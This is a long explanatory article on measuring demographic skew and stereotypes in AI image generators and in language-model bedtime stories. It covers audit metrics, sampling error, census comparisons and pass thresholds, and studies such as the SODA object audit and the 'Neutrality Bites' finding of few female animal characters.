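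A standard of equal quality doesn't answer the original question. A generator that draws excellent images of Black lawyers on request would meet that standard even if all twenty of its images for the prompt "a lawyer" showed White people.

### Following the request and nothing more

On this view, the user asked for lawyers and got them, so there is nothing to correct. Anyone who wants a particular mix can ask for it, and the developer should not add one.

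Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, found some support for this among users. They used a language model to rewrite prompts to reduce stereotypes, which cut their stereotype score for occupations by 69%. They then interviewed 17 people recruited through Reddit, who often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had expected. The rewritten prompts also tended to produce more generic pictures. This sample can't represent users in general, and people may expect a stereotype without wanting it. In the larger study by Sim and colleagues, most people wanted pictures that matched the real distribution or were more even.

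A generated picture of a person has to show someone, so choosing no standard means accepting whatever mix of people the generator learned from its training data, even if that mix leaves out a group completely.

Nizam and Davis let users declare their own target, such as equal shares, US figures, global figures or a mix of their own. They don't claim that any target is correct, only that the choice should be visible. This seems right for people who care enough to choose. But most people who want a picture of a lawyer won't open a menu of demographic targets, so the developer's default will still determine what they see. In Nizam and Davis's experiments, that default was global figures where available and equal shares otherwise.

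### Measuring the distance from a standard

Once an auditor has chosen a standard, total variation distance can summarise the skew across several groups in one number. For a generated distribution *P* and a standard *Q*,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where *x* runs over the groups. Suppose an auditor compares 100 generated lawyers with a standard close to the US population:

| Group | Generated | Standard | Difference |
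|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Black | 5% | 13% | 8 |
| Hispanic | 5% | 20% | 15 |
| Asian | 10% | 7% | 3 |

The differences add up to 46 points, and half of that is 23, so the distance is 0.23. To match the standard, 23 of the 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group. The same pictures have a distance of 0.55 from equal shares. If the profession were 80% White, 5% Black, 5% Hispanic and 10% Asian, the distance would be zero.

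Chance alone produces some distance. If a generator matched the 60/13/20/7 standard perfectly, a sample of 100 pictures would rarely contain exactly 60 White people, 13 Black people and so on. For a group with true share *p*, the average error in a sample of *n* pictures is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 100 pictures, the average sampling error is 3.9 percentage points for White people, 2.7 for Black people, 3.2 for Hispanic people and 2.0 for Asian people. Half the sum is 5.9 points, so a generator that matched the standard exactly would still score about 0.06 on average. It would score about 0.13 with 20 pictures and about 0.02 with 1,000. An auditor who reports a distance of 0.08 from 100 pictures has therefore found little beyond sampling error.

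The measure can also miss the loss of a small group. If a generator replaced every Black lawyer with a White one and otherwise matched the profession, its true distance from the profession would be only 0.05, about as large as the sampling error with 100 pictures. Auditors should therefore publish each group's share alongside the total.

Testing each trait separately can also hide a skew in how traits combine. A set of pictures showing ten White women and ten Black men would pass equal-shares tests for both gender and race, even though it contains no Black women. Jung and colleagues look for the combination of traits with the largest gap. If the standard includes only two races and two genders, each of the four combinations should make up 25% of the pictures. In this set, two combinations make up 50% each and the other two are missing, so the distance from the standard is 0.5.

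### A census comparison of three generators

Mucher and colleagues audited three image models against US census figures. They wrote 50 prompts of each of three kinds: "A person who works as a [occupation]", "A person from [geographic area]" and "A person with the last name [surname]". Each prompt then asked for a plain ID-style portrait. They generated 100 pictures per prompt with each model, 45,000 in all. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every picture as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or other.

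The table shows the average distance from the census figures:

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Place | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Surname | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

All of these are far above what chance would produce. The researchers give narrow margins of error, about half a point either way for the overall averages, but these seem to cover only random variation in which pictures were sampled. The distances varied widely between prompts, so a different set of 150 prompts could easily move an average by two or three points. Stable Diffusion's distance would still be higher after a change of that size.

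The choice of prompts matters too. For each racial group, Mucher and colleagues picked occupations, places and surnames in which that group was highly represented. This makes it easier to see whether a generator responds to such associations, but averages over these prompts don't describe ordinary use.

Two generators can be the same distance from the standard but have different faults. Imagen overrepresented White people in the occupation prompts by 20%. Its 15,000 pictures included only 172 people labelled Black, about 1%, although the prompts included places with large Black populations and surnames common among Black people. For every prompt where the census share of Black people was above 5%, Imagen's share was lower than the census share. Flux also underrepresented Black people, but its errors were less extreme.

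Compared with the US census, Stable Diffusion drew fewer White people and many more Asian people. Mucher and colleagues point out that its mix looks more like the world's population. Stable Diffusion scored worst against the census, but it might do best in an audit that used global figures. It also produced the widest range of skin tones, which the score doesn't measure.

All three did well on a few surnames, with every distance below 0.1 for "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim". This success is debatable, because a generator that racially stereotypes people by surname would get the same score when nearly everyone with that name belongs to one group.

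The results for Hispanic people are the least reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 300 pictures themselves. Their agreement with Gemini averaged 0.715, slightly below their agreement with each other, which was 0.786. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.463. Gemini often labelled people as Hispanic when the researchers had labelled them as White. Such errors directly affect the distance, because moving a picture from one group to another changes both groups' shares.

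Mucher and colleagues also checked how similar the faces within each group were. They converted the faces to embeddings and subtracted the average similarity between groups from the average similarity within a group. In all three models, people labelled Black resembled each other more than people in the other groups did. The gap for Flux was 0.110, even though Flux drew the most varied faces overall. A generator could therefore make exactly one lawyer in twenty Black and still give those lawyers nearly identical faces.

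This finding needs a comparison with photographs, because the program that computes the embeddings may be worse at telling real Black people apart, which would explain part of the gap. Some of the samples are also small. Imagen's darkest-skinned faces were much more alike than its lighter ones, with a similarity of 0.405 against 0.183 for the next group, but there were only 40 of them.

The University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias* is a public tool that lets others repeat the audit. It makes 15,000 pictures with a chosen model and compares them with US figures.

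### The legal argument for proxies

Mucher and colleagues chose occupations, places and surnames partly because American courts are already familiar with them as proxies for race. In discrimination law, a *proxy* is a feature that doesn't mention race but is correlated with it. Bias against "ethnic" names can be evidence of discrimination in hiring, as can refusing mortgages by neighbourhood in lending. Courts have also looked at oddly shaped voting districts that separate Black neighbourhoods from White ones.

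The researchers want a method that public bodies, such as school districts, can use when buying AI products. Requiring a generator to meet racial targets would be legally risky in the United States. In a 2023 case about university admissions, the Supreme Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". A government that told a company which people its generator should depict might also be forcing the company to express a message, which the First Amendment restricts.

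The researchers argue that an audit is legally safer if it only measures. Courts have accepted tests that classify people by race to detect discrimination in housing and employment, because the tests don't give out benefits by race. New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software. The researchers also cite a 2025 case in which a federal court in Texas declined to block a rule that made platforms disclose how their algorithms work. A year earlier, an appeals court had rejected a California requirement that companies assess whether their content might harm children. It seems easier for governments to make companies disclose facts about how a system works than to make them give opinions about harm.

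This argument is reasonable, but none of these cases concerned an image generator, and Mucher and colleagues say only that their method is "arguably" permitted. The comparison with lending is also loose, because a rejected borrower has lost a loan, while nobody has a legal claim to appear in a picture of a lawyer. The precedents may therefore help a school district defend its decision to run an audit, but they do not show that the skew it finds is unlawful.

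The protection could also disappear once the district acts on the numbers. If it rejects every generator with a distance above 0.3, it has set a demographic target. Outside the United States, the precedents don't apply, and an auditor would need local figures and different proxies, since the same surname can be associated with different racial groups in different countries.

### Naming a target and setting a pass mark

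Choosing a standard doesn't settle how closely a tool's output must match it. Smith and colleagues use the term *target fairness* for audits that name an ideal and measure the distance to it. *Threshold fairness* adds a rule for passing or failing, ideally one that allows for sampling and labelling errors. For example, an audit might set the target that generated lawyers should match the demographics of the profession, then pass the tool only if between 2.5% and 7.5% of them are Black.

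Smith and colleagues surveyed audits and found that many set targets but few set a threshold for passing. The two kinds can be hard to distinguish. They list Naik and Nushi's audit as an example of target fairness in one place and of threshold fairness in another, presumably because Naik and Nushi count the occupations within five points of the labour figures but never say how many would be enough.

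Jin and colleagues are among the few who set a pass mark. They adapted the *four-fifths rule* from American employment practice, under which a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is less than four-fifths of another group's. Their target is equal shares, and a group passes if its share is within 20% of that target, which for two genders means between 40% and 60%. This is more lenient than the original rule, because a 40/60 split passes even though 40 is two-thirds of 60.

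All nine generators had failing average scores. On a scale where 0 is an equal split and 1 is a single group, a score below 0.2 passed. The best score was 0.36 for gender, by DALL·E 3, and 0.435 for skin tone. These failures are too large to be due to chance, but the rule would be harsh on a generator close to passing. With five skin-tone groups, each group has to make up between 16% and 24% of the pictures. In a sample of 100, a perfectly balanced generator would miss that range for any given group about a quarter of the time.

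*Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different kind of standard, under which a system fails if a group is absent from a set number of relevant pictures in a row. With a limit of twenty, at least one in every twenty lawyers would have to be Black, so the long-run share could not fall below 5%. This rules out the long runs without a Black lawyer that a matched generator produces by chance. But the count covers all users' pictures in sequence, so one child could still see six White lawyers while the Black lawyer appeared in someone else's picture.

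Smith and colleagues think an exploratory audit can report what it finds without setting a pass mark. They want one when a developer claims to have achieved fairness or somebody has to approve a product, because otherwise any reduction in the gap can be presented as success. However, a pass mark is harder to defend than a target. An auditor has to explain why 7% would be acceptable and 8% would not, and no law or industry standard sets the number.

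Testing a tool against a pass mark also requires more pictures than many audits collect. If one of 20 pictures of lawyers shows a Black person, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%, which is almost the 25% that each of four groups would have if shares were equal. To show that the share lies between 2.5% and 7.5%, an auditor would need about 300 pictures of lawyers, even if exactly 5% of them showed Black people.

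## Stereotypes in how people and places are shown

A generator can show a wide mix of people and still depict some groups worse than others. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in OpenAI's DALL·E. Prompts that named an occupation produced people with a range of skin tones, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI's safeguards. But the houses generated for "an African man standing next to a house" looked simpler and more worn-down than those for an American man. Counting how many people from each group appear can't reveal this difference, because the prompt already specifies who is shown.

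### What the prompt requires

An auditor can tell a stereotype from a detail that the prompt requires by asking whether a good picture could leave the detail out. For example, a picture of "a wheelchair user" needs a wheelchair, but a picture of "a Pakistani man" doesn't need a prayer cap.

In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), Pakistani focus group participants made the same distinction. They did not object to headscarves in a picture of Eid, a religious festival, but generators also put headscarves on Muslim women in other scenes. One participant noted that in the output for "Political protest in Pakistan", every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long tunic with loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps, although many Pakistani men wear Western clothes.

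Some stereotypes are visible only across a set of images, such as when every man is shown in a shalwar kameez. Others are visible in a single image, such as one that turns a disabled person into a superhero. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two kinds when sorting 17 disability stereotypes from an earlier study.

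Some prompts make this test hard to apply. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) reports that nearly 100% of one generator's pictures of "a person with a disability" included a wheelchair. The prompt doesn't require one, since many disabilities are invisible, but a picture with no sign of disability may look as though the generator ignored the request. When Mack and colleagues asked people to choose pictures for a presentation about disability, many wanted the person to "look" disabled, and some accepted a stereotype to get that. The reasonable complaint is that the generator uses the same sign of disability in nearly every picture.

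Bianchi and colleagues think some requests have no acceptable answer. Poor people can look like anyone, so any picture of "the face of a poor person" relies on an assumption about who is poor.

### Changing one word in the prompt

The simplest test compares the pictures produced by two prompts that differ in one word. If the pictures differ consistently, that word is the likely cause. Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for men of several nationalities, each "with his car". The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were in bad condition. When the prompt didn't mention a car, "an Ethiopian man" often produced people who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce scenes of war.

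The paper shows two randomly chosen pictures for each of these prompts and gives no counts, so it establishes that an ordinary prompt could produce such pictures but not how often this happens.

The researchers generated 100 pictures of each household object with no place named, then more "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa". They averaged the CLIP embeddings for each continent and checked which average was closest to each picture made without a place name. North America was closest for 100% of backyards, 99% of front doors and armchairs, and 96% of kitchens. The comparison did not include Europe, so a European-looking door would probably count as North American, and "Western" may describe the default better than "American".

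In the United States, cooks are more likely than chefs to be White, but chefs have more prestige and earn nearly twice as much. Stable Diffusion generated mostly non-White cooks and mostly White chefs, according to labels from CLIP. If the model had only exaggerated the real difference between the two workforces, its cooks would have been White more often than its chefs, so the images seem to follow prestige instead. However, CLIP may itself associate a chef's clothes with White people, and the researchers used no other labeller.

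Bianchi and colleagues then wrote prompts that explicitly contradicted the stereotypes they had found:

| Counter-prompt | What Stable Diffusion drew |
|---|---|
| "a white poor person" | Mostly people with darker skin, some with features such as blue eyes |
| "a white terrorist" | Many men with the long beards of the Middle Eastern stereotype |
| "an African man and his fancy house" | A simple hut or broken structure |
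| "an African man and his mansion" | The same kind of house |
| "a wealthy African man and his house" | The same kind of house, with the man now in a suit |

A lack of suitable photographs on the web can't be the whole explanation, because Google Image Search returned one of an African man in front of an ornate house. The researchers conclude that the generator is "fundamentally unable" to separate poverty from Blackness, but a few examples can't establish that. Early versions of Stable Diffusion often ignored parts of a prompt, so some of these failures may have little to do with race.

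When researchers asked DALL·E for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled people in the images seemed to be listening to somebody else. The problem disappeared when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde", so DALL·E could draw a woman leading a meeting. This is an example from the first page of results rather than a rate, but the comparison makes it much more convincing than a failed prompt alone.

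### Head tilt, smiles and the size of the face

Pose and framing can differ between groups even when the people, clothes and settings are similar. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) measured three such details in 768 portraits. They asked DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) for a "color portrait photograph" of a man or a woman, in two rounds about four weeks apart.

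They chose details that earlier research connects with low status. Photographs and paintings tend to give men's faces more of the frame, which can affect how competent a person seems. Women tend to tilt their heads and smile more, and viewers associate both with lower dominance. A program located points on each generated face and calculated the results:

| Measure | Men | Women | Effect size (d) |
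|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture filled by the face | 13% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Sideways tilt of the head | 5.6° | 7.7° | 0.35 |
| Curve of the lips, smiling faces only | 14.0° | 16.6° | about 0.8 |

The averages combine very different results from the generators. DALL·E showed all three patterns. Midjourney gave men larger faces but tilted men's and women's heads about equally. SDXL drew men's and women's faces at the same size, perhaps because it responded to "portrait" with close-ups, and showed only a small difference in head tilt.

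Weinmann and colleagues had planned to count smiling and non-smiling faces, but every person DALL·E drew was smiling, as were 97% of SDXL's, while Midjourney drew only two smiles in total. The count would have found almost no gender difference in any of these tools. They instead measured the angle between a line joining the corners of the mouth and a line from each corner to the middle of the lips, which is larger in a broader smile. Because they chose this measure after seeing the pictures, the smile result is weaker evidence than the two results from measures they had planned.

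A two-degree difference in head tilt is hard to see in any one portrait. The difference may also match ordinary photographs, where women smile more than men, especially when they know someone is watching. Whether that makes the difference acceptable depends on what the generated portraits are compared with.

The same study tested how adding a trait to the prompt changes who appears. SDXL drew women in 87.5% of 64 pictures for "person" and in none of 64 for "competent person". Across the three generators, the share of men rose from 26.6% to 76.6% when "competent" was added. This is a 2.9-fold increase in probability. The paper's figure of "9.03 times more likely" is a ratio of odds. Adding "warm" made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to produce more women.

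### Emotions that change the person

An emotion word in an image prompt should change a face's expression but not the kind of person shown. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested whether this holds for eight open generators, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The researchers asked each for "a photorealistic portrait of a [emotion] person, front-facing", using six emotions and a version that named none. They made 1,000 pictures per prompt with each generator, 56,000 in all, and labelled them with the FairFace classifier.

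The emotion often changed the person too. These are some of the largest shifts, averaged over the eight generators:

| Label | No emotion named | Emotion named |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–39 | 80.3% | 40.4% (angry) |
| Aged 40–59 | 7.5% | 53.8% (angry) |
| White | 49.0% | 81.4% (disgusted) |
| Asian | 26.3% | 2.1% (disgusted) |
| Male | about 58% | 73.9% (sad) |
| Low attractiveness | 3.4% | 46.0% (disgusted) |

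The total variation distance from the neutral pictures, averaged over gender, race and age, was 0.48 for "angry" and 0.17 for "happy". This means that, on average, nearly half of the "angry" pictures would have to change category on a given trait to match the distribution in the neutral ones.

A frown might make a classifier overestimate someone's age, which would produce this result without any change in the people shown. The researchers checked for this by naming both the group and the emotion in the prompt. FairFace's labels still mostly matched the requested age and gender, so the shifts in those traits are probably real. The attractiveness score has no comparable check. They tested it on faces generated from prompts with "attractive" or "plain", so a wrinkled nose may be affecting the score.

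The generators' stereotypes only partly match human ones. People tend to associate anger with men but sadness and fear with women, whereas the generators drew more men for all three. The researchers suspect the generators learned a rough link between negative emotions and older White men from captions, but they didn't trace this link in any training data.

Chinese-language prompts gave similar results in the Chinese generators, with one exception in the neutral pictures. Kolors drew women 46.2% of the time for English prompts and 0.3% of the time for Chinese ones, even though neither version named a gender. Results from English prompts may therefore be a poor guide to what a Chinese user gets.

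The audit also tested whether some combinations of traits appeared less often than expected. It reports that FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image produced fewer young Black women than their separate shares of young people, women and Black people would predict. In 1,000 pictures, Stable Diffusion produced 6 when about 23 would be expected, a gap too large to be chance. FLUX produced 19 instead of 25, and Qwen-Image 17 instead of 21, but these gaps could easily be chance.

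### Objects made "for" a group

A picture can contain a stereotype even if nobody is in it. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* introduces SODA, an audit of eight everyday objects, including cars, laptops and teddy bears. The researchers prompted five image generators for each object, first without naming a group and then "for" each of nine groups, such as women, elderly people or Black people. Each generator made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000. A vision-language model proposed visual features to compare, such as a car's body type, and then recorded those features in every picture.

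To compare two groups, SODA uses *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions of a feature for two groups, and *M* is their average, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M).

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If every car for men is a sedan and every car for women is a hatchback, it is 1. If 15 of 20 cars for men are sedans and 15 of 20 for women are hatchbacks, it is only 0.19, although most people would still call that a strong pattern. A score well below 1 can therefore reflect a large difference.

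The body type of cars got the maximum score of 1 for gender. The score comes entirely from GPT Image-1, the only generator whose feature list included "body type". The similar feature "body style", recorded for three other generators, scored 0.60.

When prompts named no group, the generated objects looked most like those for middle-aged people and White people, with average divergences of 0.22 and 0.23. Objects for elderly people and women differed most, at 0.30. The researchers infer that the default object suits a middle-aged, White user. The phrase "for middle-aged people" may also change the picture less because it suggests little that a generator could draw. Chance also adds to these scores. SDXL's scores averaged about 0.22, yet only 18 of its 72 comparisons were clearly different from chance.

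Not every difference here is clearly a stereotype. Someone who asks for "a car for women" presumably expects it to differ from other cars, and women's and men's real preferences may differ too. The researchers accept this and object mainly to exaggeration, but they had no data on what women or men actually buy. In their most extreme example, Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro drew menstrual cups when asked for a "cup for women", which looks more like a defensible interpretation of an ambiguous request than a stereotype. The toasters are stronger evidence. GPT Image-1 made them silver by default but nearly always light pink for women, and nothing about making toast explains that difference.

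### Variety within a group

Two groups can also differ in how much variety the generator gives each of them. SODA measures the lack of variety in a feature as

concentration = 1 − entropy / maximum entropy,

which is 1 when all the pictures share one value. The maximum depends on how many values the auditor allows. If half the laptops are pink and half are white, concentration is 0 on a list of two colours but 0.67 on a list of eight. Scores for different features are comparable only if the lists are equally detailed.

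FLUX.2 Pro made all 20 laptops for women rose gold, and GPT Image-1 made all 20 teddy bears for Black people chocolate brown. The paper reports 852 such uniform results and calls them 26.6% of all combinations of generator, object and group, but there are only 360 of those combinations. 852 is 26.6% of 3,200, the number of sets of feature values, which include those from prompts that named no group. Two of the eight features record whether text appears on the object or in the background. Some of the 852 may therefore just mean that all 20 pictures had no writing, so 26.6% isn't the rate of stereotyping.

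More variety can also result from a generator's failure to follow the prompt. SDXL and Imagen 4 had the lowest concentration, partly because their pictures often didn't follow the instruction to show one product and no people. This happened in 56% of SDXL's pictures and 22% of Imagen's. An auditor who doesn't check whether the pictures follow the prompt may rate a generator better because of its mistakes.

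For people, auditors usually compare embeddings. Mucher and colleagues did this and found that faces labelled Black resembled each other more than other groups' faces did. Embeddings can also show which members of a group a generator uses to represent the whole group. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures from a general disability prompt with pictures from prompts for specific disabilities. If the general pictures closely resemble those of one disability, the generator is treating that disability as typical.

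### What members of the group notice

All of these measures require someone to decide beforehand what to look for. Qadri and colleagues instead consulted 36 people with cultural knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. In the first of two 90-minute sessions, participants discussed what makes a representation good or bad. They then suggested subjects and prompts, which the researchers used to prepare 120 prompts for four generators. In the second session, each participant reviewed four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

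Participants from Bangladesh and Pakistan noticed that the generators often showed the whole region as India. A prompt for "Bangladeshi Language Day" produced Hindi text instead of Bengali. Pictures of the Bangladesh Liberation War showed men in turbans, who looked to one participant like Indian soldiers. The saris looked Indian too. An audit that used only the label "Asian" or even "South Asian" would have counted all of these people as correct.

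Some images were stereotyped because of what they left out. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and a participant from Pakistan said it lacked markets, frescoes, old buildings and carved wood. A Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy) found that pictures of daily Dalit life showed dirt and hardship but none of the community's songs, dances or celebrations. A prompt for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali produced an upper-caste celebration. A program that lists the objects in a picture can't report that a dance is missing if it has no category for that dance.

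The study can't be used to estimate how common these failures were, because four pictures per prompt are too few and the researchers chose which ones participants saw. The participants all spoke English and many were academics, so poorer and rural people might have objected to other things. The observations about Dalits come largely from one person. The confusion of Bangladesh with India is better supported, because it recurred across several unrelated prompts.

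*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports a similar study of disability, based on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. Besides wheelchairs and unhappy faces, the participants found wrongly drawn assistive devices and scenes that looked like horror films. A count of visibly disabled people would have included all these pictures. The participants also disagreed about what good representation would look like, so a developer can't settle the matter by consulting one disabled person.

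Once people have identified a stereotype, a program can sometimes count it. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* used a system that detects objects and other concepts in pictures to count the stereotypes Mack had found. Besides the wheelchairs, it found that "a chronic illness" often produced people in hospital beds with their faces covered. Other stereotypes are harder to turn into rules. When two researchers on the 2026 disability study coded pictures for four groups of stereotypes, their agreement beyond chance was between 0.74 and 0.79 for three groups but only 0.37 for medical or deathly imagery. They gave the same answer about that imagery for 90% of the pictures, but the score is low because it was rare, and two people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance.

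The choice of prompts also limits what participants can find. Qadri and colleagues wrote the final prompts for their study. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility* (2025), 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or access needs wrote and edited their own prompts, as they would in ordinary use. They identified harms in which disability overlaps with race and class. A list of prompts about disability alone could easily miss these harms.

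### Counter-prompts on newer generators

Newer generators repeat at least some of these failures. The SODA researchers reran their test on Nano Banana 2, which Google released in 2026. It drew silver laptops by default, but all 20 laptops for women were rose gold, with floral decoration. Maurya and colleagues found that three later generators drew low-income families with darker skin, so the link Bianchi and colleagues found between poverty and dark skin has also persisted in some form.

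Counter-prompts now have a clearer effect than they did on early Stable Diffusion, though not always a good one. The SODA researchers added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts for cars and sofas and measured the change:

| Generator | Gap between groups | Concentration within groups |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

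GPT Image-1's cars for men and women became more alike, partly because they all moved towards a single design. The changes in how concentrated the designs were were not statistically significant overall, so the smaller gap is the better-supported result. The researchers had picked cars and sofas for their large gaps, and unusually large gaps tend to shrink when measured again. This can explain little of the fall, because replacing "for" with "targeted at" changed the average gap by only 0.4%. Asking for "a wide range of styles" reduced the average gap by 11.6%, only slightly more than the 10.6% reduction from writing "designed for".

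Users can add such a phrase only if they notice the stereotype. In an experiment with 103 people, Mack and colleagues found that a one-page guide to disability stereotypes made participants less likely to choose stereotyped pictures. They then interviewed ten people who could generate pictures of their own. Some recognised a stereotype and rewrote the prompt to remove it, but the new pictures still showed it.

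## Stereotypes in generated stories

A prompt for a bedtime story usually leaves out the hero's gender, the parents' roles and the ending, so the language model supplies them. Tools such as Google's Gemini Storybook write and illustrate such stories for families, and the text can be stereotyped even if the pictures aren't. Auditors need to examine the stories themselves, because simpler tests may not reveal these stereotypes. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which standard bias scores had no significant correlation with scores from longer, realistic tasks, including bedtime stories.

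### Scoring one story prompt

In an invented example, an auditor sends a model the prompt "Write a short story about a bear who builds a boat" 100 times. The bear is "he" in 45 stories and "she" in 5, and the other 50 use "it" or repeat "the bear". The bear is therefore female in 5% of all the stories but 10% of those that give it a gender. The auditor can also count roles, and might find that a mother packs the lunch in 30 stories and a father in 2. The counting program must identify which character each pronoun refers to, since the only "she" in a story may be the mother.

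An open prompt like this shows the model's defaults. To test whether the model treats groups differently, the auditor changes one detail, such as adding "for my daughter" to 100 prompts and "for my son" to another 100. If the bear sails off alone in 30 of the stories for daughters and 55 of those for sons, the gap is 25 percentage points.

An auditor who hadn't thought of counting solo voyages could compare the words instead. If a word appears *a* times among *A* words in one set of stories and *b* times among *B* words in the other, a simple score is

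z = [ln(a / (A − a)) − ln(b / (B − b))] / √(1/a + 1/b).

For any single word, chance rarely produces a z-score above 1.96. If "kind" appears 60 times for daughters and 30 times for sons, in 10,000 words each, its z-score is 3.1. If it appears 6 and 3 times in 1,000 words each, the ratio is the same but the z-score is 1.0. An auditor who tests thousands of words will still find some above 1.96 by chance.

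A second language model can also judge the stories in pairs, one from each set, on whether giving one to a daughter and the other to a son would reflect a harmful stereotype. Chance should produce about as many pairs that reverse the stereotype as pairs that fit it, so subtracting the reversed pairs corrects for chance. If 30 pairs in 100 are judged stereotyped and 12 reversed, the net rate is 18%.

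A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. If the bear were male in every story, the pronoun count would be extremely skewed, but comparing stories for daughters with stories for sons would show no difference in the bear's gender.

### Female characters in 23,800 animal stories

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), a University of Washington study, used an open prompt and counted pronouns. The researchers asked six language models to continue, in up to three sentences, a story in which an animal announced that it had to go somewhere and then arrived. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (river, farm, kitchen or store) and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. They generated 50 stories for each combination, 23,800 in all.

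They chose animals partly because earlier research had found a stronger gender skew in human-written stories about animals than in those about people. They also guessed that developers had given less attention to gender stereotypes in stories about talking bears than in stories about doctors.

In 57.2% of the stories, the main character was neutral or had no gender, usually because the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. The main character was male in 40.6% of the stories (9,673) and female in 2.2% (513). Of the 10,186 main characters with a gender, 5.0% were female.

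Walsh and journalists from The Pudding, a data journalism site, had earlier run a similar test on people. The 1,327 survey participants completed a story about an animal going to a river, without knowing that the study was about gender. The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025) also counted more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books.

| Source | Male | Female | Neutral or no gender | Female share of gendered characters |
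|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all destinations | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 5% |
| Six models, river only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% | 8% |
| People, river only | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 25% |
| Children's books | 66.1% | 31.3% | 2.6% | 32% |

The fairest comparison is between the two river rows, where people were nearly five times as likely as the models to create a female character. Finkley and colleagues report a sixfold difference, but they compare the models' stories about all four destinations with human stories about the river alone. The models also wrote fewer male characters than people did.

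The books are a less direct baseline than the survey. A writer can easily avoid pronouns for three sentences but not for a whole book, and The Pudding also counted titles such as "Mr." and family roles such as "mother". About 30 of the books came from each decade since 1950, so the average reflects many old attitudes. The Pudding recruited survey respondents from its readers and social media followers, who may not be typical. Still, the models' female share is so far below both baselines that these problems are unlikely to explain the gap.

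Labelling errors don't explain it either. Finkley and colleagues checked 200 stories by hand and found that their program's labels were about 95% accurate, but one in five of its female labels was wrong. If that rate held across all the stories, there would be about 410 female characters, or 4% of those with a gender, instead of 513.

The skew was strongest for a few animals. Only 19 of 3,400 dogs and 8 of 3,400 bears were female, and more than half of the female characters were cats. Temperature made little difference. Stories set in the kitchen had slightly fewer female characters than those set at the river, so the models weren't simply matching female characters to kitchens.

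### Does neutrality explain the gap?

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have almost erased female characters by steering their models towards neutral language to counteract gender bias. Walsh calls this explanation "our hypothesis" in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). Outsiders can't check it because the companies don't publish enough about their training.

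The results for individual models give it mixed support:

| Model | Neutral or no gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |

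The most neutral models did not consistently have the fewest female characters, as would be expected if neutral language were pushing them out. Mistral fits that pattern, but OLMo was the most neutral of the six and had the second-highest share of female characters. Among OLMo's gendered characters, the female share was close to the 25% in the human survey. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had hardly any female characters.

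The results for dogs are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. In the river stories, the models left dogs' gender unstated less often than people did (35.9% against 43.3%). Yet across all destinations, fewer than 1% of the models' dogs were female, compared with 12.7% of the dogs in the survey. Neutral language can't explain why nearly all the dogs given a gender were male, so the models must also have a strong male default.

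Some of the neutral language may come from the common English habit of calling an animal "it", rather than from an effort to avoid bias. People did so in 17% of the survey stories. OLMo 3 would be a good model for testing this because it is open source. Researchers could compare versions from before and after the tuning that shapes its behaviour to see when the neutral language appears.

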